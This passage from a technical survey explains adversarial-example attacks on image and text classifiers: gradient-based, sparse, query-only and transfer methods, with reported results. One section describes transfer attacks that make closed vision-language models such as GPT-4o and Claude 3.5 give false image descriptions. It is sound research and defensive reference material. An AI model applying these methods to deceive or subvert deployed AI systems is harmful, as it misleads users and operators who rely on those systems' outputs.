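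In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) extended this formula to neural networks. At each step, DeepFool uses the gradient at the current point in place of w and moves to where the resulting linear estimate of the score is zero. It repeats this until the label changes. The search can end exactly on the boundary, so DeepFool lengthens the final perturbation by 2% to cross it.

With many classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to each of the other labels and moves towards the nearest one. For each other class k, let fₖ be the logit of k minus the logit of the original label, and let wₖ be the gradient of that difference. The nearest class l is the one with the smallest |fₖ|/‖wₖ‖₂, and the step is

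r = |fₗ| · wₗ / ‖wₗ‖₂².

The nearest class may not have the second-highest logit. For example, an image might have logits of 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "ostrich". If the gradient of the difference between the dog and cat logits has length 2, the estimated distance to "dog" is 1/2 = 0.5. If the gradient of the difference between the ostrich and cat logits has length 8, the estimated distance to "ostrich" is 2/8 = 0.25, so DeepFool moves towards "ostrich".

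Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that DeepFool usually needed fewer than three steps. On GoogLeNet, its average perturbation had an ℓ2 norm 0.19% as large as the image's, compared with 4.7% for the one-step sign method. Measuring by ℓ2 puts the sign method at a disadvantage, because Goodfellow and colleagues designed it for ℓ∞ budgets. In an ℓ∞ comparison on four smaller networks, the sign method's perturbations were 1.9 to 3 times as large as DeepFool's. DeepFool also found slightly smaller perturbations than the penalty method on a small MNIST network, and took 110 milliseconds per image instead of more than 4 seconds.

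The size of the perturbations mattered when Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used the altered images for further training. Five extra rounds on DeepFool images made the MNIST networks about 50% more robust, measured by distance to the boundary. Training on the larger sign-method perturbations sometimes made networks less robust. The researchers suspected that overly large changes caused this. To test the idea, they doubled and tripled the DeepFool perturbations before training, and the resulting network was less robust than one trained with the original perturbations.

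DeepFool doesn't guarantee the smallest change, because it stops as soon as the label changes. In the earlier example with two inputs, it would stop after one step of length 1.67, although the boundary is only 0.93 away.

### The Carlini and Wagner method

Carlini and Wagner kept the idea of a penalty but built it from logits. For a target label t, with Zᵢ for the logit of class i, their ℓ2 search solves

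minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ),

where f(x′) = max(highest Zᵢ(x′) among i ≠ t − Zₜ(x′), −κ).

The perturbation is δ, and κ is a margin that the user sets. With κ = 0, f is positive while any other label has a higher logit than the target label and zero otherwise, so once f reaches zero, raising the target logit further doesn't reduce it. The constant c now multiplies the label term, so a larger c puts more weight on flipping the label relative to keeping the change small.

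Carlini and Wagner chose this function after testing seven candidates on MNIST. Another candidate used the same difference between the target and its strongest rival, but computed it from probabilities instead of logits. With randomly chosen targets, the probability version succeeded in 44% of cases and the logit version in every case. They explain that small changes to the image barely affect the target's probability near the original image, but affect it strongly near the boundary. A constant c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large later, when the search should also keep the perturbation small.

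#### Keeping pixels within range

Pixels must stay between 0 and 1. Clipping after every step interferes with optimisers that use momentum, because it changes the input without changing the running sum of gradients. Carlini and Wagner instead search over new variables wᵢ and compute each pixel as

x′ᵢ = ½ (tanh(wᵢ) + 1).

Tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so every value of wᵢ gives a valid pixel. For example, wᵢ = 0 gives 0.5, wᵢ = 2 gives 0.98 and wᵢ = −2 gives 0.02. The search can then use any optimiser, and they chose Adam, which combines momentum with a separate step size for each variable.

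The search must also round each pixel value to a whole brightness level. The perturbations were so small that rounding undid some flips, but a further search that changed one pixel value at a time always restored them.

#### Searching for c

In their tests, values of c below 0.1 rarely produced a flip, while values above 1 always did but led to larger perturbations. The best choice was usually the smallest c that worked. Its perturbation was within 5% of the best found with any c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%. Their comparison of candidate functions used 20 rounds of binary search over c, with 10,000 Adam steps in each round, or 200,000 steps per attack. Rony and colleagues later found that the best c on MNIST ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000, so a single c for all images would not have worked well.

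This method always found a flip on the three datasets that Carlini and Wagner tested. The table lists the average ℓ2 size of the changes, with DeepFool for comparison. The "easiest" column is for the wrong label that needed the smallest change, except on ImageNet, where it is for an untargeted search. Carlini and Wagner approximated the hardest label on ImageNet using 100 randomly chosen classes.

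| Images | DeepFool, untargeted | Carlini–Wagner, easiest label | Random label | Hardest label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.11 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet | 0.91 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |

An ImageNet picture given to the network has 268,203 entries. A perturbation of length 0.96 spread evenly across them would change each entry by 0.0019, about half a brightness level.

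The ℓ∞ norm needs a different penalty because it depends only on the largest entry of the change. Its gradient is zero for every other entry, even one that is almost as large, so the search can keep lowering one entry while another grows to become the largest. Carlini and Wagner penalise every entry that exceeds a threshold τ, and multiply τ by 0.9 each time all the entries fall below it. On ImageNet, the largest change to any entry averaged 0.004 for untargeted flips, or about one brightness level.

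#### The margin κ

The smallest change that flips the label barely crosses the decision boundary, so the classifier's confidence in the wrong label is low. To get a more confident wrong label, the user raises κ, the margin by which that label's logit must exceed its closest rival's. If the logits are 6 for "ostrich" and 2 for its closest rival, the gap of 4 is enough for κ = 3, but with κ = 10 the search keeps trying to widen it. The result is the smallest change the search can find that gives the chosen margin, which one can convert into a probability.

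Carlini and Wagner varied the margin κ to test whether adversarial examples made for one MNIST network also fooled a second, trained on a separate half of the data. The share that did rose steadily from κ = 0 and levelled off near 100% at about κ = 20. When the second network had undergone defensive distillation, reaching that level took κ = 40. Pushing an example well past the first network's boundary therefore helps it fool another network whose boundary is slightly different.

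### Letting the radius shrink and grow

Much of the cost of the Carlini and Wagner method comes from repeating the search for each c. Rony and colleagues avoid c altogether in a method called DDN, for "decoupled direction and norm". The gradient determines the direction of the perturbation, while a simple rule determines its length. The radius shrinks by 5% if the current input already has a wrong label and grows by 5% if it doesn't. For an untargeted search on an image x with the true label y, it works as follows:

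```
start:    x' = x,  radius ε = 1
repeat K times:
    gradient:  g = gradient of J(x', y) with respect to x'
    step:      v = (x' − x) + α · g / ‖g‖₂
    radius:    if the label of x' is wrong:  ε = 0.95 · ε
               otherwise:                    ε = 1.05 · ε
    project:   x' = x + ε · v / ‖v‖₂
    clip:      bring every pixel back between 0 and 1
               and round it to a whole brightness level
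return the x' with a wrong label that is closest to x
```

The loss J is the ordinary cross-entropy. Scaling the gradient to length 1 keeps the step from becoming tiny when the loss is nearly flat. The step size α falls from 1 to 0.01 during the run.

Near the boundary, the input's label alternates between right and wrong. Each pair of changes multiplies the radius by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so the search approaches the boundary in small steps. The 5% rate also allows very small perturbations within 100 steps. If every step succeeded, the radius would shrink to 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, which rounds to a change of one brightness level in a single pixel.

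Rony and colleagues compared three untargeted searches on 1,000 images from each dataset. Sizes are averages over the images that each search flipped:

| Images | Search | Average number of gradients | Flipped | Average ℓ2 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DeepFool | 98 | 75.4% | 1.97 |
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner | 54,007 | 100% | 1.40 |
| MNIST | DDN | 100 | 100% | 1.46 |
| ImageNet | DeepFool | 41 | 98.5% | 0.38 |
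| ImageNet | Carlini–Wagner | 21,309 | 100% | 0.47 |
| ImageNet | DDN | 100 | 99.6% | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | DDN | 1,000 | 100% | 0.36 |

On MNIST, DDN came within 5% of the Carlini and Wagner result using about 1/540 as many gradients. On the ImageNet pictures, 100 steps of DDN took less than 10 minutes, while the Carlini and Wagner method took more than 35 hours. DeepFool's low success rate on MNIST may be partly due to the software, since Carlini and Wagner's version of DeepFool had flipped the label of every image on a network of the same design.

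The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN), the predecessor of *HO-FMN*, also adjusts the size of the perturbation as it goes. It alternates between changing the radius that limits the perturbation and moving the perturbation itself. According to *HO-FMN* (2024), FMN starts with an unlimited radius so the search can explore freely, then reduces the radius for as long as the input keeps a wrong label. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021), which introduced FMN, reports that it works with the ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. FMN found smaller perturbations than competing searches for ℓ0 and ℓ1, but only matched them for ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

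The augmented-Lagrangian method keeps a penalty but adjusts its weight during a single run, raising it while the label is still right and lowering it after a flip. This removes the need for a separate search over c. APGD-min runs the fixed-budget search APGD at several budgets and narrows the gap between the largest budget that failed and the smallest that worked.

### Changing only a few entries

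A search can't minimise the number of changed entries by following that number's gradient, because the number stays the same when a changed entry moves a little further and jumps by one when an unchanged entry moves at all. Researchers have therefore used other ways to decide which entries to change.

The saliency-map method of Papernot and colleagues changes an image two pixels at a time. In Carlini and Wagner's description, α is a pair's total effect on the target logit, and β is its total effect on all other logits. The method considers only pairs with a positive α and a negative β, and picks the pair with the largest −α·β. For example, a pair with α = 3 and β = −2 scores 6 and beats a pair with α = 5 and β = −1, which scores 5. The method changes the chosen pixels to an extreme value and repeats until the label flips or it reaches a limit on the number of changed pixels.

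Carlini and Wagner's ℓ0 search works in the opposite direction. It starts by letting every pixel change and uses their ℓ2 method to find a flip. It then restores the pixel whose change contributed least to the flip, keeps that pixel fixed, and searches again. It stops when the ℓ2 method can no longer find a flip by changing the remaining pixels.

Removing pixels from the set that may change worked much better than adding them to it. For random target labels on MNIST, both methods always succeeded, but the saliency-map method changed 56 pixels on average and Carlini and Wagner's search changed 16, or 2% of the image. For the hardest labels, the saliency-map method changed 180 pixels on average and failed in 2% of cases, while Carlini and Wagner's search changed 33. The saliency-map method could not run on ImageNet, because comparing every pair of entries would take about 2³⁶ operations per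 step. Carlini and Wagner's search needed to change 48 of an ImageNet image's 89,401 pixels for an untargeted flip, 410 for a random label and 5,200 for the hardest label.

The newer σ-zero search replaces the count of changed entries with a smooth approximation, in which an entry changed by δᵢ contributes δᵢ²/(δᵢ² + σ). With σ = 0.001, a change of 0.3 contributes 0.989 and a change of 0.001 contributes only 0.001. The search can follow the gradient of this sum. It also resets entries to their original values if their change is below a threshold, which it raises when the label flips and lowers when it doesn't.

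Su and colleagues changed only a single pixel. Their search represents each candidate change by five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its colour. It combines candidates to make new ones and keeps those that bring the classifier's output closest to the attacker's goal. Even a 32 × 32 picture allows about 17 billion combinations of position and 8-bit colour, so the search can test only a tiny fraction of them. It needs no gradient, but it can succeed only where changing one pixel is enough to flip the label.

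### How concentrated ℓ1 changes need to be

Searches with an ℓ1 budget tend to concentrate the change on a few pixels. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) tested whether this concentration is necessary by keeping the ℓ1 budget and capping the change to any single entry. Without a cap, a search could use up their ImageNet budget of 20 on just 20 entries. With a cap of 4/255, it would have to change at least 1,275 entries to use the whole budget.

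They tested three searches on six combinations of dataset and network, using networks without adversarial training. In all 18 cases, a cap of 32/255 or lower preserved at least 95% of the original success rate, with a median of 97%. The median drop in the largest single change was 80%. They measured how widely a perturbation spreads by dividing its squared ℓ1 size by its squared ℓ2 size. For the perturbation (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0), this gives 0.49/0.25 = 1.96, close to 2, the number of entries that changed. The median of this measure almost tripled.

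The cap has to apply during the search. Clipping a finished perturbation removes part of the change when the search can no longer make up for it elsewhere. This lowered the success rate by up to 88 percentage points compared with applying the cap at every step. Results for adversarially trained networks varied more, so Shirian and colleagues do not recommend one cap for every classifier.

In two of the 18 cases, the success rate went up under the cap. On one ImageNet network, an ℓ1 version of APGD flipped 63.5% of the images without a cap and 67.25% with a cap of 4/255. Every perturbation allowed under the cap was also allowed without it, so the uncapped search must have failed to find some perturbations that flip the label.

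### How close the searches come to the true minimum

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), Carlini, Katz and colleagues measured how much larger the changes found by search were than the true minimum, using a network small enough for exact calculation. The network classified MNIST digits with 97% accuracy and had three hidden layers of 24 ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A solver called Reluplex can treat such a network as linear equations and on–off choices, and either find a flip within a given distance or prove that none exists. Starting from a flip found with the Carlini and Wagner method, they repeatedly narrowed the range containing the minimum distance until it was less than 0.001 wide.

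Carlini and colleagues used ten images and all nine wrong labels for each, which gave 90 cases per network and norm. For ℓ∞ on the ordinary network, the solver finished 38 of the 90 cases before the time limit. The true minimum averaged 0.038 in these cases, compared with 0.042 for the iterative search, and the average improvement per case was 11.6%. For an adversarially trained version of the network, the solver finished 81 cases, and the average improvement was again 11.6%. They report that "in many instances" the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the best iterative result. These figures cover only the cases the solver finished, which may not be typical of the rest.

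In the worst cases, the gradient initially led the search away from the nearest input that flips the label and towards a different local minimum. Starting a small step towards that nearest input fixed the problem, but starting after random steps didn't help much. An attacker who doesn't already know where that input is therefore can't rely on random restarts to find it.

Exact minima can also be used to test defences, and masked gradients cannot distort the results. In the 35 cases that the solver finished for both networks, adversarial training raised the average minimum from 0.039 to 0.165. In seven of those cases, however, a smaller change flipped the adversarially trained network's label than the ordinary network's.

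Early exact solvers could handle only networks with a few hundred units. Later ones can handle larger networks, but the problem is NP-complete, so any known exact method can take exponential time in the worst case. For networks too large for exact solvers, researchers still compare the changes found by different searches. On an adversarially trained MNIST network, Rony and colleagues found changes with an average ℓ2 size of 2.08 using the Carlini and Wagner method, 1.84 using DDN and 4.96 using DeepFool. Taking the smallest change for each image lowered the average to 1.69, so none of the three searches was best on every image.

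Scionis and colleagues extend this approach to a large pool of searches. For each image, their standard is the smallest distance that any search finds. They also divide a limited number of queries among the searches, because some gain little from running longer. A larger pool or more queries can only lower the estimate, but even searches that agree may all have missed a smaller change that flips the label.

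### One perturbation for many images

The smallest flips described so far are each specific to one image. A universal perturbation is a single perturbation that changes the labels of most images it is added to. One can exist for a detector whose score is a weighted sum, because adding r changes every image's score by the same amount, w·r. A perturbation that lowers the score by just over 3 therefore flips the label of every image with a score between 0 and 3, as long as no pixel reaches the end of its range.

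In a neural network, the gradient differs between images, so a perturbation that flips one image's label may do little to another's. One way to build a universal perturbation, a single v that flips the labels of many images, is to start with v = 0 and go through a collection of images. If x + v still has the original label of x, a search such as DeepFool finds a small extra change that flips it, and the procedure adds that change to v. It then projects v back to within a fixed size limit. After each pass, it measures the share of labels that v changes and stops when that share is high enough.

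Each addition or projection can undo an earlier flip, so the procedure may need several passes. The result also depends on the order of the images, so the same collection can produce different universal perturbations. One has to test v on new images to find out whether it works beyond those used to build it.

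## Searching without access to the gradient

Nearly all the searches described so far need the classifier's weights, because they calculate a gradient layer by layer. An outsider who can only submit inputs and read the outputs can't do that. Researchers now call this the black-box setting, and an early example is Lowd and Meek's spammer, who sent test messages to a filter. Some classifiers return a confidence score with each label, while others return only the label, which gives a search much less information. The outsider can also run a gradient search on a different classifier and submit the result to the original one.

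### Estimating the gradient from scores

The direct way to estimate a gradient is to move one pixel value at a time, up and then down, and see how the score changes. For a picture with 268,203 entries, this takes 536,406 queries for a single gradient. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, instead change all the entries at once along random directions. They draw n directions u₁ to uₙ, whose entries come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If P is the probability of the chosen label, the estimate is

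g = 1/(2nσ) · sum over i of [P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ,

where σ is a small number. Each direction costs two queries, and its weight in the sum depends on how much the probability differs between the two.

The detector with the score 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.5x₃ has the gradient (2, −3, 0.5), but the searcher sees only scores. Suppose the first random direction is (0.5, −1, 0). A move of σ along it raises the score by 4σ, and the opposite move lowers it by 4σ, so this direction gets the weight 4 and contributes (2, −4, 0). If the next direction is (1, 0.5, −1), the two scores are equal and it contributes nothing. The average after four queries is (1, −2, 0), which has the right signs for x₁ and x₂. More directions would bring the estimate closer to the true gradient.

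The search then takes the usual PGD steps, using the sign of the estimated gradient. Ilyas and colleagues tested it on Inception v3 with randomly chosen target labels and an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, or about 13 brightness levels. They used 1,000 ImageNet pictures, but only 100 for the label-only search.

| What the search sees | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 |
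| Top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

When the classifier returns only its top label, the attacker can't see the target label's probability at the original picture. The search therefore starts from a picture of the target class and alternates between moving closer to the original and raising the target's probability. If the classifier returns no probabilities at all, the search instead uses the share of slightly noisy copies that still get the target label, which takes many queries to measure. At the $2.40 per 1,000 queries that Ilyas and colleagues quote for one commercial service, a median search would cost about $28 with all the probabilities and about $6,500 with labels alone.

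### Square Attack

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, do not estimate a gradient. Their search makes a random change, keeps it if the scores improve, and otherwise discards it. The loss is the true label's score minus the highest other score, so it falls below zero when the label flips. With an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the search runs as follows:

```
start:    x' = x plus vertical stripes one pixel wide,
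          each +ε or −ε at random in each colour channel
repeat up to 10,000 times, until the label is wrong:
    size:    take the side of the square from a fixed schedule
    square:  pick a random position and, in each colour channel,
             add either +2ε or −2ε to the whole square
    clip:    bring every value back between x − ε and x + ε,
             and between 0 and 1
    query:   keep the new x' if its loss is the lowest so far,
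             otherwise go back to the previous x'
```

Adding 2ε and then clipping sets the change to +ε across the whole square in that colour channel, whatever it was before, except where a pixel reaches black or white. The search therefore uses the full budget at nearly every pixel throughout. In a 224 × 224 picture, the first squares are 50 pixels wide and cover 5% of the picture. The schedule halves the area eight times, reducing the width to 3 pixels.

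The square shape suits convolutional networks, which slide small square filters across the image. A compact block completely covers more filter windows than the same number of scattered pixels. On a ResNet-50, the search needed an average of 73 queries with squares and 339 with scattered pixels.

Andriushchenko and colleagues ran untargeted searches on 1,000 ImageNet pictures with ε = 0.05. The query counts cover successful searches only.

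| Network | Success rate | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 99.7% | 197 | 24 |
| ResNet-50 | 100% | 73 | 11 |
| VGG-16 | 100% | 31 | 1 |

The median of 1 means that the random stripes alone flipped at least half of the labels on VGG-16. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 11,550 queries above, because here any wrong label counted as a success.

Random search can also expose masked gradients. Andriushchenko and colleagues took MNIST networks that Mądry and colleagues had trained against ℓ∞ perturbations and tested them with ℓ2 perturbations of size up to 2.5. PGD with 100 restarts left a robust accuracy of 36.0%. A single run of Square Attack, which uses random search, lowered it to 2.4%, so most of the apparent robustness was due to label flips that PGD had missed.

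### Walking along the boundary

When a classifier returns only labels, small changes to a picture are informative only near the decision boundary, because elsewhere the label stays the same. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, therefore start from a picture whose label would be wrong for the original and move it towards the original while keeping that label.

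For an untargeted search, their Boundary Attack starts from random noise, redrawing it if it happens to get the original's label. For a targeted search, it starts from a picture of the target class. Each iteration then has two parts:

- **Sideways step.** The search draws a random direction and moves along it, adjusting the result so that its distance from the original stays the same. It then checks the label.
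- **Step inwards.** If the label is still wrong, the search moves a little closer to the original and checks again. It keeps the new position only if the label is still wrong.

If the boundary is nearly flat at the scale of the sideways steps, about half of them should keep the wrong label. The search shortens these steps when far fewer than half keep it and lengthens them when half or more do. It adjusts the inward steps similarly and stops when their size is close to zero.

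In one example, the search starts from a photograph of a Dalmatian and moves towards one of a tiger cat. The classifier correctly labels the starting picture "Dalmatian", so that picture is not an adversarial example. After about 10,000 queries, people clearly see a cat and no trace of the dog in the picture, but the classifier still labels it "Dalmatian".

Running the Boundary Attack until it stops improving takes much longer. On ResNet-50, Brendel and colleagues needed an average of 1.2 million queries per picture, while DeepFool needed about 7 forward and 37 backward passes and the Carlini and Wagner method needed 16,000 of each. The Boundary Attack found very small changes using only the classifier's labels. Its median perturbation was about 15% larger than DeepFool's and a third smaller than Carlini and Wagner's.

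### HopSkipJump

The Boundary Attack discards steps that restore the right label, even though they also show where the boundary lies. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) estimates the direction of the boundary using both the steps that restore the right label and those that don't. For an ℓ2 search, iteration t has three steps.

**Bisection.** The search tests the midpoint of a straight line from the original x to the current picture, which has a wrong label. If the midpoint's label is wrong, the midpoint replaces the far end of the line. If the label is right, the midpoint replaces the near end. Suppose the label changes 30% of the way from the original. The search tests 50% (wrong), 25% (right), 37.5% (wrong) and 31.25% (wrong), so after four queries the boundary lies between 25% and 31.25%. Ten queries narrow this range to about a thousandth of the original line's length.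 The search then continues from xₜ, the end with the wrong label.

**Direction.** The search draws B random directions u₁ to u_B, each of length 1, and tests the label at xₜ + δuᵢ for a small distance δ. Let φᵢ be 1 if that label is wrong and −1 if it is right, and let φ̄ be the average of these values. The estimated direction is

v = 1/(B − 1) · sum over i of (φᵢ − φ̄) · uᵢ.

This adds the directions that lead to a wrong label and subtracts those that lead back to the right one, so v points roughly at right angles to the boundary. Subtracting φ̄ reduces the error caused by xₜ lying slightly to one side of the boundary. For example, suppose the true direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the four draws are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The first two give a wrong label and the others give the right one, so v points along (1, 1), 8 degrees from the true direction. The number of draws is 100 in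 the first iteration and grows with √t.

The search moves from xₜ along v, starting with a step of length ‖xₜ − x‖₂/√t and halving it until the new picture has a wrong label. This picture is further from the boundary than xₜ, and the next bisection brings it back to the boundary at a point usually closer to the original.

Chen and colleagues compared the two searches on 100 correctly labelled ImageNet pictures and a ResNet-50 network. The table gives the median ℓ2 distance from the original after a fixed number of queries.

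| Search | Objective | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | any wrong label | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| HopSkipJump | any wrong label | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| Boundary Attack | chosen label | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| HopSkipJump | chosen label | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

If spread evenly over the picture, a distance of 9.75 changes each entry by about 6 brightness levels, and a distance of 0.84 changes each by about half a level. On CIFAR-10, about 70% of the untargeted HopSkipJump results were within an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255 after 1,000 queries. The Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to reach that rate. Targeted searches still required many queries. On ImageNet, the median ℓ∞ distance for a chosen label was 0.091 even after 20,000 queries, well above the limit of 0.05 that Ilyas and colleagues used.

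### How far query counts have fallen

Later label-only searches save many queries by restricting the possible directions. With an ℓ∞ budget, successful perturbations often change every entry by the full amount, so the search only has to choose a sign for each entry. The simplest version of RayS starts with all signs positive, flips one at a time, and keeps each flip that shortens the distance to the boundary.

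If the earlier detector, 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.5x₃, gives an input a score of 1, moving along the direction (1, 1, 1) brings the score to zero when every entry has changed by 2. Flipping the direction's first sign reduces this distance to 0.22. Flipping the second as well would make the score rise, so the search undoes that flip. Flipping the third reduces the distance to 0.18, the minimum for this detector. On pictures, RayS flips large blocks of signs first and then smaller ones.

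RayS still needs a bisection to measure each distance. *ADBA* (2024) avoids many of these bisections by testing two directions at the same distance. If only one gives a wrong label, that direction is better, even though the boundary's exact position is unknown.

*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also improves the starting direction. Its method, DPAttack, derives random signs from the strength of coarse and fine patterns in the original picture, without querying the classifier. Along this direction, the decision boundary of a ResNet-50 was 0.078 away on average, compared with 0.315 for uniform random noise. DPAttack then flips whole runs of equal signs, so it doesn't break up the starting pattern.

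In an untargeted test on 200 ImageNet images with ResNet-50 and ε = 0.05, DPAttack flipped 55% of the labels within 50 queries, 97.5% within 1,000 and all of them within 3,000. With the 3,000-query limit, the median search took 39 queries. ADBA flipped 22.5% within 50 queries and 93.5% within 1,000, while HopSkipJump flipped 20.5% within 1,000.

The figures for HopSkipJump look too low. They show a success rate of only 21% at 5,000 queries, but Chen and colleagues had reported a median ℓ∞ distance of 0.017 for a ResNet-50 after the same number of queries, which puts more than half of the pictures well within the budget. The improvement is still large by Chen and colleagues' figures, because HopSkipJump's median distance after 1,000 queries was 0.057, so at most half of its results were within 0.05.

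DPAttack also worked on four commercial image-labelling services, succeeding 75% to 100% of the time at ε = 0.05, with medians of 21 to 23 queries. It was less successful against adversarially trained networks. Within 1,000 queries, its best version flipped 50.5% of the labels on an ImageNet network and 22.5% on a CIFAR-10 network. All these searches were untargeted, and Liu, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their starting direction may be of limited help in reaching a chosen label.

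Two papers improve searches for the direction in which the boundary is closest. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) adds momentum to the search and reports better query efficiency than 13 other methods. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) guides the search with another classifier that the searcher can inspect, and reports an advantage over 11 methods.

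### Transfer from one classifier to another

A searcher with full access to a similar classifier, called the surrogate, may not need to query the target during the search. They run a gradient search on the surrogate and submit the finished picture to the target. The picture transfers if it flips the target's label too.

Success rates vary widely. Szegedy and colleagues reported 5.9%, and Dong and colleagues reported 48.8%. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) gives a range from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two models, the dataset and other factors.

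Searching against several surrogates at once raises the success rate, because a perturbation that flips the label on all of them is less likely to depend on the quirks of one. A common method averages the surrogates' logits and follows the gradient of the loss for that average. In *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization* (2022), a baseline search against four ImageNet networks flipped at least 97.6% of the labels on those four and between 86.6% and 91.3% on three others. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) reports an average success rate of 82% against eight defended classifiers, using undefended surrogates.

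These rates count any wrong label. Transferring a chosen label is harder, because both classifiers have to make the same mistake. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, found that targeted examples made with the methods of the time almost never received the chosen label from another network. When they searched against several networks together, a large proportion of the examples transferred with the chosen label.

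### Transfer to closed vision-language models

Vision-language models answer questions about pictures in free text instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels, so researchers have to decide what counts as a wrong description. *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) uses another model to score the captions. Pictures made with the standard momentum method against a single ResNet-50 fooled GPT-4o in 22.0% of cases and GPT-5.2 in 36.3%. The best method reached 84.3% on Grok.

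*Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) uses the open model ALBEF as its surrogate. It counts an attack as successful if the score from CLIP, a model that rates how well a text matches a picture, falls below a threshold. Averaged over thresholds from 0.20 to 0.40 in steps of 0.005, the success rate was 67.71% for Claude 3.5 and 67.46% for GPT-4o.

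A caption with a similarity of 0.30 counts as a success at 20 of the 41 levels, whether or not it describes the picture correctly, so the success rate does not show that two thirds of the captions were false. The comparison between methods is more informative. The new method raised the rate by 15 percentage points on Claude 3.5 and by almost 9 on GPT-4o.

A targeted search tries to make the model describe something specific that is not in the picture. In an example from *SGHA-Attack* (2026), GPT-4o describes a monkey as a "baseball player" preparing to pitch. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses a source picture to alter and a target picture whose content the model should describe. The search uses several image encoders, networks that turn a picture into lists of numbers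 called features. Within an ℓ∞ budget, it brings the source's features closer to the target's, both for the whole picture and for groups of small patches. It also varies brightness and colour balance so that the result depends less on any one encoder.

Jia and colleagues then submit the altered picture with the prompt "Describe this image". They want the model to give a description related to the target picture, so a wrong description of the source picture is not enough. They report that their method consistently outperformed earlier transfer attacks on both open and closed models.

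## Changing words, files and table entries

A search on pictures can change a pixel by one brightness level, which nobody sees. Text has no such small steps, because no word lies halfway between "dull" and "slow". A text classifier reads a list of tokens from a fixed set, and a search can only exchange some tokens for others. Each token is a word, a piece of a word or a single character. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) states that text classifiers are highly sensitive to tokenization, the way a program cuts text into tokens. A typing error that a reader hardly notices can split a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces.

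Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) point out in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* that readers can see every change to a text, and that replacing one word can drastically alter its meaning. Networks turn each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a search can calculate a gradient for those numbers. But a small step along the gradient usually ends at a point that matches no word, and moving every word to its nearest neighbour produces odd sentences.

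Even a small edit can therefore change the property, so the search needs explicit rules about which edits it may make. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) sort such rules for text into four kinds, covering meaning, grammar, overlap with the original spelling, and whether a reader would suspect tampering. Changing Shakespeare's "summer's day" to "winter's day" replaces only one word but breaks the meaning rule. Changing "Shall I compare thee" to "Shall I compares thee" keeps the meaning but breaks the grammar rule.

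Even a rule that ensured every change kept the text's meaning would not always preserve the property. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates Modern English from Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but can change the correct label.

### Replacing one word at a time

*TextAttack* (2020), a software library for these searches, describes each one by its goal, the edits it can make, the rules that limit them and the method for choosing among them. A common method works as follows:

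```
rank:    remove each word in turn and record how far
         the right label's score falls
for each word, starting with the largest fall:
    list:    collect the replacements that the rules permit
    try:     run the classifier on the text with each of them
    keep:    if some flip the label, return the text that is
             closest in meaning to the original
             otherwise keep the replacement that lowers the
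             right label's score most, if any lowers it
report failure if no words are left
```

In an invented example, a classifier labels the review "The story is thin, but the actors make it a delightful evening" positive with 91% confidence. Removing "delightful" lowers the score by 33 percentage points, removing "actors" lowers it by 7, and removing any other word changes it less, so the search starts with "delightful". The rules exclude "dreadful" as a replacement because it reverses the meaning, and "delights" because it breaks the grammar.

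| Replacements in the review | Confidence in "positive" |
|---|---|
| none | 91% |
| delightful → charming | 84% |
| delightful → lovely | 79% |
| delightful → pleasant | 62% |
| delightful → pleasant, actors → performers | 57% |
| delightful → pleasant, actors → cast | 44% |

The search keeps "pleasant" and moves on to "actors". Replacing it with "cast" changes the label to negative with 56% confidence, although a reader would still call the review favourable. The search has changed two of the 12 words, or 17%, and used 18 queries: one for the original, 12 for the removals and five for the replacements.

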